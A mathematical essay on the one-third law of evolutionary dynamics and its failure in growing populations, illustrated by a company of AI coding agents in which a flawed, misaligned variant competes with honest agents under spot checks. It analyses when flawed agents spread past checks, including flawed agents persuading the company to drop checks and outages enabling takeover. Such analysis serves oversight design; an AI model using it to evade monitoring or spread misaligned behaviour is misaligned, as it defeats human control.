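So what happens when the variant is rare counts for more than what happens when it is common, and the weight of each stage is the number of residents left. In a large population we can replace the number of variants i by the share x and the sum by an integral:

φ ≈ 1/N + β ∫₀¹ (1 − x)Δ(x) dx

The last two steps follow the proof given by Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*.

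The simplest coordination game is the one that Ashcroft and colleagues simulate, with a = d = 1, b = 1 − x* and c = x*. Its payoff difference is exactly x − x*. The integral of (1 − x)x from 0 to 1 is 1/6, and that of (1 − x)x* is x*/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives

φ ≈ 1/N + (β/2)(1/3 − x*)

The correction is positive if x* is below one third and negative if it is above. Ashcroft and colleagues therefore restate the law as follows. When selection strength increases from zero, the variant's fixation probability at first rises if x* < 1/3 and falls if x* > 1/3.

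In the coding company, the payoff difference is only a fifth as large, 0.2(x − x*), so the correction is too:

φ ≈ 1/N + 0.1β(1/3 − x*)

With a hundred agents and β = 0.1, the weak-selection approximation gives a lone flawed agent a 0.93 percent chance of takeover with spot checks and a 1.08 percent chance without them. The full formula gives 0.93 and 1.07 percent. The approximation requires Nβ times the payoff difference to be small, and the one-third law can fail when that product isn't small.

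None of this depends much on the exact replacement rule. Wu and colleagues show that the same result holds for any rule under which a small payoff difference shifts the odds of replacement in proportion to its size. A steeper rule has the same effect as a larger β. The law also holds in the Wright–Fisher model, where the whole population is replaced each generation. *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift* (Pfaffelhuber and Vogt, 2012) proves it by tracing lines of descent backward in time. In that version, weak selection favors a type that starts out rare if and only if the type is fitter than average when it makes up one third of the population.

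### Why one third

The algebra gives the number, but it doesn't explain why the fate of a variant that starts as a single agent should depend on its payoff when it makes up one third of the population, a share it will almost certainly never reach. Ohtsuki and colleagues explain this by following the variant from its first appearance until it either dies out or takes over.

They begin with a neutral variant and count only the steps that change the number of variants, since nothing is at stake when an agent replaces one of its own type. Starting from one variant, the average number of such steps taken while there are j variants is

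2(N − j)/N

In a population of a hundred, that is 1.98 steps with one variant, one step with fifty, and 0.02 steps with ninety-nine. Only one attempt in fifty reaches fifty variants, but an attempt that does is still far from both extinction and takeover. It wanders back and forth, passing through fifty about fifty times on average before it ends, which is why the figure for fifty is so high.

The number of steps is proportional to the number of residents, N − j, which is the same weight as in the derivation. Plotted against the variant's share, the weights form a right triangle that is tallest at a share of zero and falls to zero at a share of one. The triangle's center of gravity lies a third of the way from its tall side, so the variant's average share over these steps is one third.

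So during an invasion attempt, agents of both types interact with residents twice as often as with variants. A flawed agent therefore earns (a + 2b)/3 on average and an honest one earns (c + 2d)/3, and comparing the two gives the law. With spot checks, the flawed agent averages 0.987 reports an hour and the honest agent averages 1. Without spot checks, the flawed agent averages 1.017.

The count of visits to each stage assumes a neutral variant, but the law concerns a variant under selection. Ohtsuki and colleagues show that weak selection changes the count too little to matter at this level of accuracy. The argument also assumes that payoffs change linearly with the variant's share, because only then does the average payoff equal the payoff at the average share. For curved payoffs, the integral in the derivation still gives the right condition, but that condition no longer reduces to comparing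 payoffs at a share of one third.

We can also see the law by splitting a takeover into two stages, reaching the tipping share and then going on to take over. Without spot checks, the tipping share is about 25 agents. A neutral variant has a 4 percent chance of reaching 25 agents and then a 25 percent chance of taking over, so its overall chance is 1 percent. At β = 0.1, the flawed agent's early handicap lowers the first chance to 3.8 percent, but its later advantage raises the second to 27.9 percent, so its overall chance is slightly above 1 percent. With spot checks, the tipping share is about 40 agents. The handicap lasts longer and lowers the first chance from 2.5 to 2.2 percent, while the later advantage raises the second only from 40 to 41.4 percent, so the overall chance falls below 1 percent.

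Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that the law can replace many repeated invasions with one measurement. One can set up a large population in which a third of the agents are flawed and see which type earns more. Measuring a fixation probability directly requires repeating the invasion many times. In the company without spot checks, it would take around 80,000 trial runs to tell a 1.07 percent chance from 1 percent with reasonable confidence.

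### Starting with more than one variant

A faulty update could give the flaw to several agents at once. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof, 2006) derives the fixation probability under weak selection for any starting share x₀. The neutral benchmark is then x₀, since a neutral type that starts at 10 percent of the population takes over 10 percent of the time. It notes that the one-third law still holds for a fixed number of starting variants in a large population.

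When the starting group is a sizeable share of the population, their formula gives a more lenient condition, x* < (1 + x₀)/3, because the group skips the stage at which its handicap is worst. If an update gives the flaw to ten agents out of a hundred, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.37. If it affects more than twenty, the threshold is above 0.4, and selection favors the flaw even in the company with spot checks.

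### The threshold of one half

For coordination games, game theorists often instead use one half as the dividing line. They call a type *risk-dominant* if its tipping share is below one half, or equivalently if a + b > c + d. A risk-dominant type is the better choice for a player who thinks the others are equally likely to be either type.

The two thresholds rest on different comparisons, which *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) sets side by side. The one-third law compares a variant's fixation probability with that of a neutral variant. Risk dominance compares it with the probability that a single resident would take over a population of variants. In the coding company, that is the probability that one honest agent among ninety-nine flawed ones becomes the ancestor of the whole population.

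Traulsen and Hauert derive the ratio of the two probabilities. Under the replacement rule used here, it is

φ(honest) / φ(flawed) = exp(−β[Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(N − 1)])

Every payoff difference now appears exactly once, so the weights form a rectangle instead of a triangle, with its balance point at one half. In a large population, the flawed type therefore has a better chance of taking over than the other type if x* is below one half. Under this rule, this holds at any selection strength.

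With spot checks, the flawed type is risk-dominant because its tipping share is 0.4, but selection still works against its takeover. At β = 0.1, a lone flawed agent takes over a company of honest ones with a probability of 0.93 percent, and a lone honest agent takes over a company of flawed ones with a probability of 0.77 percent. Both are below the benchmark of 1 percent. Selection works against a lone agent of either type whenever the tipping share lies between one third and two thirds. Without spot checks, the two probabilities are 1.07 and 0.66 percent, so selection helps the flaw spread and hinders its removal.

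Risk dominance matters most over a very long time in which errors are rare and turn honest agents into flawed ones as often as the reverse. The company then alternates between being all honest and all flawed. With the probabilities above, it would be all flawed about 55 percent of the time with spot checks and 62 percent without. These percentages no longer apply if people restore honest agents or if flaws arise more easily than they disappear. The one-third law instead describes a single invasion and doesn't depend on how often errors occur.

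Neither threshold depends only on which type does better when it has the population to itself. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, stress that the risk-dominant type can earn the lower payoff among its own kind. If stricter honest reviewers cut the flawed agent's payoff b from 0.92 to 0.86, its tipping share would rise to 0.54. The honest type would then be risk-dominant, even though a company full of flawed agents would still close 12 percent more reports than a company full of honest ones.

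### How much it helps to beat the benchmark

A variant that satisfies the one-third law still almost always dies out. In the company without spot checks, the lone flawed agent's line dies out in 98.9 percent of cases, and selection helps it about as much as a constant advantage of 0.14 percent would. In a population of ten thousand, the benchmark chance of takeover is 0.01 percent, so a variant could have several times that chance and still die out more than 99.9 percent of the time.

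Outside weak selection, a variant that needs allies can do far better. The 2004 paper on the emergence of cooperation includes an extreme case in which variants gain an enormous amount from each other. A lone variant is then about equally likely to die out or become two. Two variants can help each other and are practically certain to take over. A single variant therefore has about a one-half chance of taking over, even in a very large population and despite starting at a disadvantage.

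For the coding company, crossing the one-third threshold makes little difference. Suppose flawed agents appear one at a time, and each one's lineage either dies out or takes over before the next flawed agent appears. At β = 0.1, the first takeover comes after about 94 flawed agents on average without spot checks and about 108 with them.

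## When does the one-third law fail even without growth?

The derivation above replaces agents one at a time, and the Wright–Fisher model replaces all of them at once. The law also holds for a large class of models between these two. Wu and colleagues credit a 2007 paper by Sabin Lessard and Véronique Ladret with proving that it holds for every process whose family tree follows *Kingman's coalescent*.

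Kingman's coalescent describes the family lines of a few agents picked from today's population. Each line runs from an agent back to its parent, the agent that the scheduler copied, then to that agent's parent, and so on. Two lines merge when they reach the same parent. In this model, lines merge only two at a time, and every pair is equally likely to merge next. Lessard (2011), in *On the Robustness of the Extension of the One-Third Law of Evolution*, gives a test for whether a process fits Kingman's coalescent. As population size increases, the chance that two random agents share a parent one step back must approach zero, and the chance that three do must approach zero faster. In a Wright–Fisher population of a hundred, these chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. In the Moran process, three agents can never share a parent one step back, because each step adds only one copy.

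The family tree also explains the number one third in another way. On average, selection changes the flawed share x by an amount proportional to x(1 − x)Δ(x), where Δ(x) is the payoff difference. If Δ(x) is proportional to x − x*, selection favors the flaw when the sum of x²(1 − x) over the whole invasion attempt is greater than x* times the sum of x(1 − x).

Both totals describe randomly chosen agents. The product x(1 − x) is the chance that, of two agents, the first is flawed and the second honest. Only one agent was flawed at the start, so the first agent's line must lead back to that founder and the second's to a different one, and the two lines have not merged. The product x²(1 − x) is the chance that, of three agents, the first two are flawed and the third is honest. The lines of the first two must have merged, while the third is still separate.

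Three lines form three pairs, so the first merger has a one-third chance of joining the right pair. The two remaining lines then take as long to merge as any other two. The total for x²(1 − x) is therefore one third of the total for x(1 − x), and the condition becomes x* < 1/3. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (2024) also identifies the one third as the chance that two particular lines out of three are the ones that merge.

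This argument works only if selection is weak enough to leave the tree almost unchanged, the payoff difference is linear in x, and only two lines merge at a time.

### Strong selection and large populations

The law fails most severely when selection is strong, and a large population is enough to make it strong. The exponential formula behind the law holds exactly at any selection strength. For the coding company at β = 0.1, it gives a lone flawed agent these chances of takeover:

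| Number of agents | Neutral benchmark | Without spot checks (x* = 0.25) | With spot checks (x* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 108 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 920,000 | 1 in 16 billion |

The agents, the payoffs and the scheduler are the same in every row. Without spot checks, a flawed agent has to get through about 25 stages at a disadvantage in a population of 100, and about 2,500 in a population of 10,000. These disadvantages add up in the exponent of the formula, so its chance of getting through them all falls exponentially with population size. Above about 1,300 agents, selection works against a flaw that would be favored under the one-third law.

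Raising the selection strength, β, in a company of a hundred has a similar effect. Without spot checks, the chance of takeover rises to about 1.17 percent at β = 0.5, falls back to 1 percent near β = 1.2, and is below 0.01 percent at β = 10. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* notes that the fixation probability can have at most one such peak or trough as β increases. Under strong selection, residents can resist a variant under the same conditions as in an infinite population, where a lone variant in a coordination game cannot spread.

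A variant that needs only one ally, like the one with a one-half chance of takeover in the previous section, can escape this. Its tipping point is about two agents at any population size, so its tipping share shrinks as the population grows.

*Fixation in Large Populations* (Chalub and Souza, 2014) classifies populations by their size multiplied by the largest difference in log fitness between the types. If this product approaches zero as the population grows, the population is in the quasi-neutral regime, and the one-third law holds. If the product grows without limit, selection dominates, even if the fitness differences shrink towards zero. Outside the quasi-neutral regime, the paper replaces one third with a critical frequency. For the coding company at β = 0.1, selection favors a flaw if its tipping share is below about 0.32 with a hundred agents, 0.27 with a thousand and 0.13 with ten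 thousand.

### When payoffs affect copying in a nonlinear way

The law holds for any copying rule that is nearly linear for tiny payoff differences, but Wu and colleagues construct exceptions in which the rule has zero slope when payoffs are equal. In one, an agent whose payoff is higher by Δ wins a replacement contest with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ³)), where Δ already includes the selection strength. Cubing makes small differences almost irrelevant compared with large ones.

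In a coordination game with a tipping share below one half, the variant's largest payoff difference is its advantage when it is common, so cubing the differences helps it. With the coding company's linear payoffs, the variant is favored when the integral of (1 − x)(x − x*)³ from 0 to 1 is positive, which requires a tipping share x* below about 0.377. A flaw with a tipping share of 0.35 would then be favored. Wu and colleagues point out that under a rule like this, the threshold generally depends on the details of the game.

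A real scheduler might have a flat region because it ignores small differences. Suppose it treats two agents as equal unless one closes at least 0.1 more reports an hour. In the company with spot checks, a flawed agent is never more than 0.08 behind, so the scheduler never selects against it. Once more than 90 percent of agents are flawed, they are more than 0.1 ahead and the scheduler starts to favor them. Selection therefore favors the flaw even though its tipping share, 0.4, is above one-third. The effect is small because the flaw must first drift to 90 agents out of a hundred, which has a 1 in 90 chance of happening.

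The opposite extreme is a scheduler that compares two agents and always copies the one with the higher payoff. The number of flawed agents can then change only in the direction that selection favors. A lone flawed agent is certain to die out in a coordination game and certain to take over if it has a constant advantage. Because even a tiny payoff difference decides every contest, there is no weak-selection limit in which the one-third law could hold.

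Even a smooth copying rule doesn't rescue the law if the payoffs themselves are curved, which is common when agents interact in groups.

### Games with more than two players

Suppose that each patch goes to four randomly chosen reviewers instead of one, so the author and the reviewers form a group of d = 5. Let aₖ be a flawed author's payoff when k of the other members are flawed, and bₖ an honest author's payoff in the same situation. In a large population, weak selection favors the flaw if

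Σₖ (d − k)aₖ > Σₖ (d − k)bₖ

where k runs from 0 to d − 1. Two earlier papers derived this condition for the Moran process, and Lessard proves that it holds for the whole class of models that follow Kingman's coalescent. The weights in a group of five are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a flawed author's payoff among four honest reviewers counts five times as much as its payoff among four flawed ones. With d = 2 the condition reduces to a + 2b > c + 2d in the notation of the two-player game.

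If the payoff difference rises by the same amount with each additional flawed reviewer, the threshold is still one third for groups of any size. But review panels usually work by counting votes. Suppose a flawed author has a fixed gain over honest authors if enough reviewers are flawed, and a fixed loss otherwise. The number of votes needed then determines how large the gain must be for selection to favor the flaw:

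| Flawed reviewers needed out of four | Gain must be more than | Tipping share must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 times the loss | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.5 times the loss | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4 times the loss | 0.42 |
| 4 | 14 times the loss | 0.51 |

A flaw with a tipping share of 0.3 fails the test if one corrupt vote is enough, but a flaw with a tipping share of one half can pass when the vote must be unanimous, if its gain is large enough. Requiring more votes still protects the company, because it raises the gain a flaw needs to pass. But the tipping share no longer measures that protection reliably, because it leaves out how large the advantage becomes once flawed agents are common.

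### Payoffs that change over time

Payoffs can also change for reasons outside the game. When selection is weak, the payoff difference at each moment adds its own small amount to the chance of takeover, so we can apply the law to the average payoffs if conditions change independently of how many agents are flawed and flaws appear at random times. For example, if the company runs spot checks only some of the time, the average tipping share lies between 0.25 and 0.4, and it exceeds one third if the checks run more than about 56 percent of the time. An individual flaw's chance of taking over still depends on whether it appears during a period of checks.

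This averaging fails if people react to the flaw. Suppose the company runs spot checks only while fewer than half of its agents are flawed, perhaps because flawed agents later persuade it to stop. The payoff difference then jumps at a share of one half, so no single tipping share describes the game, but the sign of the integral of (1 − x)Δ(x) still shows whether selection favors the flaw. Here the integral is negative, so selection works against the flaw. If the company instead starts checking only once half of its agents are flawed, the integral is positive and selection favors the flaw. Three quarters of the total weight lies below a share of one half, so checks in that range count three times as much as equally strict checks above it.

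### Bursts of copying

Even with weak selection and linear payoffs, the law fails if one agent can fill many slots at once. Biologists study this in species such as some marine animals, where a few parents occasionally produce much of the next generation. Eldon and Wakeley (2006) analyze a simple model in *Coalescent processes when the distribution of offspring number among individuals is highly skewed*. *Gene genealogies in haploid populations evolving according to sweepstakes reproduction* (2026) describes it as a model in which a single individual occasionally supplies a fixed fraction of the population. Eldon and Wakeley find five possible limits for the family tree in a large population, only one of which matches the usual theory.

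Lessard considers such skewed reproduction unlikely in most real situations, but it is easy to imagine in software. For example, after an outage the scheduler might refill half of the company's slots with copies of one surviving agent.

The family-line argument shows how this changes the threshold. The following calculation is not taken from these papers, and it assumes that weak selection adds only a small, steady bias to bursts that are otherwise neutral. Let p be the chance that the first merger among three lines joins all three. A triple merger contributes nothing to x²(1 − x), because it leaves no separate line for the honest agent. The first merger therefore joins the right pair, and only that pair, with a chance of (1 − p)/3 instead of 1/3. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so selection favors the variant if

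x* < (1 − p)/3

If each burst refills a fraction ψ of the slots from one agent, each of the three lines passes through that agent with probability ψ. All three merge with probability ψ³, and exactly two merge with probability 3ψ²(1 − ψ). Dividing the first by the sum of both gives p = ψ/(3 − 2ψ), and the condition becomes

x* < (1 − ψ)/(3 − 2ψ)

Bursts that refill a tenth of the slots lower the threshold only to 0.32. Bursts that refill half lower it to 1/4, so the variant's gain among its own kind must be more than three times its loss among residents, instead of twice. Bursts that refill 90 percent lower it to 0.08. Large bursts quickly make a rare variant common or eliminate it, so it spends little time at the intermediate shares where it has both allies to gain from and residents to displace. This agrees in direction with a 2007 result, which Lessard cites from his own earlier work, that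 highly skewed family sizes make cooperation less likely to evolve in a finite population. The direction may differ when population size can vary. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (2022) finds that large variation in offspring numbers can then favor cooperators.

Even rare bursts can lower the threshold. Suppose a company with 10,000 agents normally replaces them one at a time, but once every thousand generations refills half of its slots with copies of one agent. Ordinary replacement and bursts then cause similar numbers of mergers between pairs of lines, and the threshold falls to about 0.295. With a hundred agents, the same reduction requires a burst every ten generations, because ordinary replacement merges lines faster in a small population.

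Bursts can make takeover more likely even though they lower the threshold. Without spot checks or bursts, a lone flawed agent among 10,000 has a 1 in 920,000 chance of takeover. If the scheduler refills half of the slots with copies of one randomly chosen agent once per generation, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. A single burst can spread the flaw from one agent to half of the population, well past its tipping share, before selection has had time to remove it.

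## What happened when the game was simulated in growing populations?

Population growth lowers a variant's chance of takeover when the variant is at a disadvantage and raises it when the variant has an advantage. A variant whose flaw helps it only when enough agents share that flaw starts at a disadvantage and gains an advantage above its tipping share, so growth could either raise or lower its chance of takeover. Ashcroft and colleagues ran simulations to find out which effect is larger.

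### The model

Each simulation starts at time t = 1 with N0 = 100 agents, one of which is the variant. Agents compete for slots under the Fermi rule, the same replacement rule used to derive the one-third law. At β = 0.1, an agent that earns one unit more than its rival wins 52.5 percent of these contests. The game is again the simplest coordination game, with a payoff difference of x − x*.

Meanwhile both types grow at the same rate per agent, which the simulation sets so that the population follows

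N(t) = N0 t^γ

The growth rate per agent is γ/t, so it falls over time. With γ = 0.5, the population doubles by t = 4 and reaches 1,000 at t = 100. With γ = 1, it doubles by t = 2 and reaches 1,000 at t = 10.

In many biological models, fitter individuals reproduce faster, so the mix of types affects how fast the population grows. Ashcroft and colleagues instead set growth independently of the mix, which means agents in their model cannot speed up or slow down growth by how they behave.

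### How much drift a growing population has left

Only drift can carry a lone variant up to its tipping share, and drift weakens as the population grows. If a round is the time in which each slot changes hands once on average, a neutral takeover in a constant population of 100 takes about 100 rounds. The table shows the calculated time a growing population needs for the same amount of drift, and how strongly that time depends on γ.

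| Growth exponent γ | Rounds needed | Number of agents by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | about 240 | 300 |
| 0.5 | about 2,600 | 5,100 |
| 0.8 | about 4 million | 19 million |
| 1 | about 10⁴³ | about 10⁴⁵ |
| 1.5 | never | – |

At γ = 1.5, all the replacements that will ever happen cause only as much drift as two rounds at the founding population size. The random choice of which agents to copy into new slots adds about half a round's worth.

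*Growth-induced breaking and unbreaking of ergodicity in fully-connected spin systems* (Morris and Rogers, 2014) found the same dividing line in the voter model from physics, where each unit points up or down and copies the direction of a randomly chosen other unit. If new units copy existing ones, a system that grows at a constant rate still ends up uniform, but one whose growth accelerates settles into a fixed mix of both directions. Morris and Rogers simulated 10,000 systems that started with 64 units and gained new ones at a rate equal to the square root of their size. The final mixes matched those that a system held at 64 units reaches after only 16 rounds.

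### The coordination game

For each setting of the coordination game, Ashcroft and colleagues ran a million simulations, enough to measure a 1 percent chance to within about 0.02 percentage points. When selection was weak enough and the tipping share was low, a moderately growing population was easier to take over than one of constant size. The fixation probability rose with γ at first, peaked at an intermediate value and then fell, and it was close to zero when γ was about 1 or more.

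Their explanation has three stages. While the population is small, drift spreads the runs out, leaving the variant's share above the tipping share in some and below it in most. Growth then weakens drift. Finally, selection keeps each run on its side of the tipping share and drives the variant to fixation or extinction.

We can see why this produces a peak by separating the stages more sharply than the simulations do. Suppose that a hundred coding agents, one of them flawed, replace each other purely at random for a while. The company then suddenly becomes so large that selection decides everything, and the flaw takes over if its share is above the tipping share at that moment. Its chance of takeover depends on how long the random phase lasts:

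| Random replacements before the expansion | Chance of takeover if x* = 0.2 | Chance of takeover if x* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 6,000 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If the expansion comes too early, few flawed lines have had time to reach the tipping share. If it comes very late, drift has already eliminated one type in nearly every company, and the flaw has taken over in 1 percent of them. The flaw does better when the expansion comes between these extremes, because it then needs luck only to reach the tipping share, not 100 percent. Drift favors neither type, so the flawed share still averages 1 percent across all companies. But that average can include many companies in which the flaw has 20 or 30 percent of the slots, and selection then takes it to 100 percent in each of them.

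In the simulations, selection also lowers the variant's chances by working against it as it climbs to the tipping share. A neutral line that reaches a share of 20 percent by chance takes about 20 rounds to do so at constant size, and about 120 at γ = 0.5. With a tipping share of 0.2 and β = 0.1, a rare variant has a disadvantage of about 2 percent per round, which has a limited effect over 20 rounds but a large one over 120. With β = 0.01, the disadvantage is only 0.2 percent per round, and the variant can survive the longer climb. Moderate growth therefore helps the variant only if selection is weak. A low tipping share also helps, because it shortens the climb.

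### How a growing population gets trapped

The trap closes gradually. Take the coding company without spot checks, where the tipping share is 0.25, and set β = 0.1. The constant-size formula gives the flaw's chance of takeover from just below and just above the tipping share:

| Number of agents | Starting with 15% flawed | Starting with 35% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 62% |
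| 10,000 | 8% | 92% |
| 100,000 | less than 0.001% | more than 99.99% |

In a company of a hundred agents, being above the tipping share helps the flaw little, because drift can easily carry it back down. With a hundred thousand agents, whether the flaw starts above or below that share practically decides the outcome. A flaw that starts at 15 percent has its best chance of taking over in a company of a thousand. At that size, drift can still carry it up the remaining ten percentage points to the tipping share, and selection is then strong enough to keep it there more often than not.

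These figures assume that the company stays at the size shown. If it keeps growing, its chance of crossing back also keeps falling. Morris and Rogers worked out the consequences for a model of a magnet in which each unit tends to line up with the majority. Such a system has two stable states, mostly up and mostly down. At constant size, chance always carries it from one to the other eventually. They calculate an escape rate κ that shrinks exponentially as the system grows, so the probability of still being in the starting state at time t is

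P = exp(−∫₀ᵗ κ dt′)

In a system that grows at a constant rate, the integral stays finite no matter how long one waits, so there is a positive chance that the system never leaves its starting state. If it does switch, it is larger by then and less likely to switch back. This result supports the trapping explanation, though it comes from an approximation that treats escapes as rare. Units in the magnet flip spontaneously, so neither direction can die out for good, whereas a type of agent can die out in the model of Ashcroft and colleagues.

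### The test of the one-third law

To test the law, Ashcroft and colleagues fixed γ at 0.5 and increased the selection strength, β, from zero. They used tipping shares of 0, 1/9, 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9, and looked more closely at 9/27, 10/27 and 11/27. As β approached zero, the fixation probability approached 1/N0, or 1 percent. The neutral benchmark therefore still applies at this speed of growth if the founding population size replaces the constant population size.

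The law predicts that the probability rises with β only when the tipping share is below one third. In the simulations, it could also rise when the tipping share was one third or more. Growth isn't needed to explain a rise at exactly one third, because for a hundred agents the exact threshold under weak selection is 0.337 even without growth. But tipping shares of 10/27 (0.370) and 11/27 (0.407) are well above that threshold.

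In the sharp-expansion example, with a tipping share of 0.4, the variant's chance of takeover reaches 1.1 percent if the expansion comes after about 6,000 replacements. At constant size, drift is equally strong during the variant's early disadvantage and its later advantage. In a growing population, drift is strong while the variant is at a disadvantage and weak once it has an advantage, so the advantage affects the outcome more. The simulations show that the old threshold doesn't hold in growing populations, but finding the new one takes a separate calculation.

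### The coexistence game

Ashcroft and colleagues also simulated a *coexistence game*, in which each type does better when it is rare (b > d and c > a). One example would be a coding agent that saves effort by reusing other agents' patches, if reuse worked well among agents that write their own patches and badly among agents that all reuse. Selection then pushes the variant's share towards a stable point from both sides. In the main case, the stable share was 0.8 and β was 0.1, with 10,000 runs per setting. Moderate growth again raised the chance of fixation, and fast growth left both types present indefinitely.

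In this game, the variant starts with an advantage. If its payoff difference is 0.8 − x, the constant-size formula gives a lone variant among a hundred agents a 5.8 percent chance of takeover, nearly six times the neutral benchmark. Growth makes it less likely that the variant's first few copies all disappear by chance, as it does for any favored variant. Growth also makes it less likely that a variant that has reached 80 percent falls back to zero.

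To reach fixation, the variant then has to drift through the last 20 percentage points against selection. In a population of a hundred this is easy, because random fluctuations around the stable point are larger than that distance. Selection makes shares near 80 percent only about 1.2 times as common as shares near 100 percent. With a thousand agents the factor is about 7, and with ten thousand it is almost half a billion. The variant has time to finish its takeover if the population grows moderately, but gets stuck at around 80 percent if the population grows fast. In that case it has not reached fixation, but it does four fifths of the work, and the number of misaligned agents keeps rising with the population.

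Part of the benefit comes from population size rather than growth. *More can be better* (Pires and Broom, 2022) analyzed how a lone variant's fixation probability depends on the size of a constant population. It found that the probability can rise with population size in 12 of the 24 possible types of two-player game, including some coordination and coexistence games. In the example with a stable point of 0.8, the probability rises from 5.8 percent with a hundred agents to 7.6 percent with a thousand. But a variant in a constant population has unlimited time to take over, whereas in a growing population each delay makes the last step of the takeover harder.

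The result also depends on where the stable point lies. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.8, drift would more often eliminate the variant than complete its takeover. If it were near the middle, neither type would be likely to disappear soon. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of cooperative antimicrobial resistance in a population of fluctuating volume* (2023) shows this for two strains of bacteria. One strain replaced the other reasonably quickly only if the threshold that sets their mix was close to 0 or 1. With thresholds of 0.37 and 0.63, they coexisted for a long time.

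### How far the results can be trusted

With 10,000 runs, a fixation probability of 6 percent in the coexistence game has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so those simulations can detect large effects of growth but not small ones. The margins for the coordination game are ten times smaller.

All the stochastic results assume that the population grows as the power law N0 t^γ. Any growth that weakens drift should tend to keep a population on one side of the tipping share, but the value of γ at which the variant does best doesn't apply to a company that grows exponentially or levels off. If the company stops growing, drift stops weakening, and how reliably the population stays on its side then depends on its final size. In the coding company, a flaw that had reached 35 percent would be nearly certain to take over if growth ended at a hundred thousand agents, but far from certain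 if it ended at a thousand.

Assuming equal growth rates is a stronger restriction. A flawed agent that also fills new slots faster can gain share even when it is below its tipping point. In these simulations, its share cannot rise on average from below that point.

Ashcroft and colleagues offer a simplified description using stochastic differential equations, but don't prove their main results. The equations track the average change and random fluctuations without following individual agents. An appendix adds a further approximation, which they call ad hoc.

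Czuppon and Traulsen (2018), in *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations*, derive a formula for a related model. Both types reproduce at the same constant rate, and competition kills agents with low payoffs more often. The population stops growing near an equilibrium size and then fluctuates randomly around it. Under weak selection, a lone variant has a better chance of taking over than a neutral one if and only if b > d, that is, if it earns more against residents than residents earn among themselves. In a coordination game b is always below d, so selection would work against a lone variant whatever its tipping share.

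Czuppon and Traulsen conclude that the one-third law fails in their model, and they compare this to the breakdown that Ashcroft and colleagues observed. However, the two failures go in opposite directions. In the growing populations, selection can favor variants with tipping shares above one third, while under the formula it would oppose even variants with tipping shares below one third. The formula also assumes a tipping share close to one half, where the one-third law already predicts that selection opposes the variant. It therefore doesn't test the law where their predictions would differ, and it neither confirms nor contradicts the simulations.

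Czuppon and Gokhale (2018), in *Disentangling eco-evolutionary effects on trait fixation*, extend this model to interactions among three or more individuals. They find that changing the selection strength also changes how the population size varies over time, so they cannot cleanly separate the two effects. Ashcroft and colleagues can separate them only because they set population growth independently of the game. That assumption fits a company whose managers decide how many agents to run, but fits less well if the agents' work determines how many the company can afford.

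The simulations also add or replace one agent at a time. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* shows that very uneven copying can reverse the direction of selection when population size varies. If the variance in offspring numbers is above a threshold, a coordination game behaves like a coexistence game, and vice versa. A rare variant that needs allies would then gain share on average instead of losing it, so there would be no tipping share below which growth could trap it.

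### Recovery from a bottleneck

A population that has just collapsed and is growing back goes through the stages of the trapping explanation in quick succession. The bacterial experiment by Wienand and colleagues measured how much of the randomness comes from the small number of survivors and how much from the regrowth. Each well started with only a few cells from a large mixed culture, between about 3 and 20 on average, so chance alone made the wells differ. According to their formula, the variance of a strain's share across wells is

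(2 − e⁻ᵗ) × x₀(1 − x₀)/N₀

where x₀ is the strain's share in the original culture, N₀ is the average number of cells per well at the start, and t is measured so that the growth rate is one. The factor in front rises from 1 to 2, so regrowth adds at most as much variance as the initial sampling did. The measured distributions agreed with simulations of the same process.

Rapid regrowth therefore does little by itself to help a rare variant. As in the urn with one red marble, a flaw that starts with one agent in a hundred rarely gets above 5 percent, far below a tipping share of 25 percent. The collapse before the regrowth is more dangerous. Suppose 10 percent of a large company's agents are flawed, and after an outage it restarts from ten agents chosen at random. There is a 7 percent chance that at least three of the ten are flawed, which puts the flaw above the tipping share of the company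 without spot checks. If the company then grows back quickly, selection will usually complete the takeover. If the company had stayed large, selection would almost certainly have eliminated the flaw.

Repeated bottlenecks can also end a coexistence that growth has preserved. In the bacterial model of *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of cooperative antimicrobial resistance in a population of fluctuating volume*, the mix of strains fluctuated strongly whenever the population shrank to about a hundred cells. Either strain could then replace the other, even from a stable mix of roughly equal shares. Similarly, if a company lets its fleet grow until honest and flawed agents coexist and later cuts it back to a hundred, drift could then eliminate either type.

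## What threshold replaces one third when the population grows?

The simulations of Ashcroft and colleagues show that growth can help variants with tipping shares above one third, but they don't locate the new threshold. Published calculations for weak selection mostly hold the population size fixed. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, give a method that works for any fixed population structure and size. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* extends the calculation to three competing types, also at constant size. Czuppon and Traulsen let the size vary but give no threshold that depends on the growth rate.

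The following derivation is not taken from these papers. It extends a constant-size proof by Pfaffelhuber and Vogt to a population whose size changes.

### Measuring time by drift

Suppose again that each agent takes over other agents' slots at a rate of 1/2 per day and loses its own at the same rate, so a company of a hundred agents has about fifty replacements a day. These are the rates in Ashcroft and colleagues' model if one unit of its time is a day.

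Each day, replacement adds x(1 − x)/N to the variance of the flawed share x. A day in a company of a thousand agents therefore causes only a tenth as much drift as a day in a company of a hundred. We can correct for this by measuring time with a clock that slows down as the company grows:

dτ = dt/N

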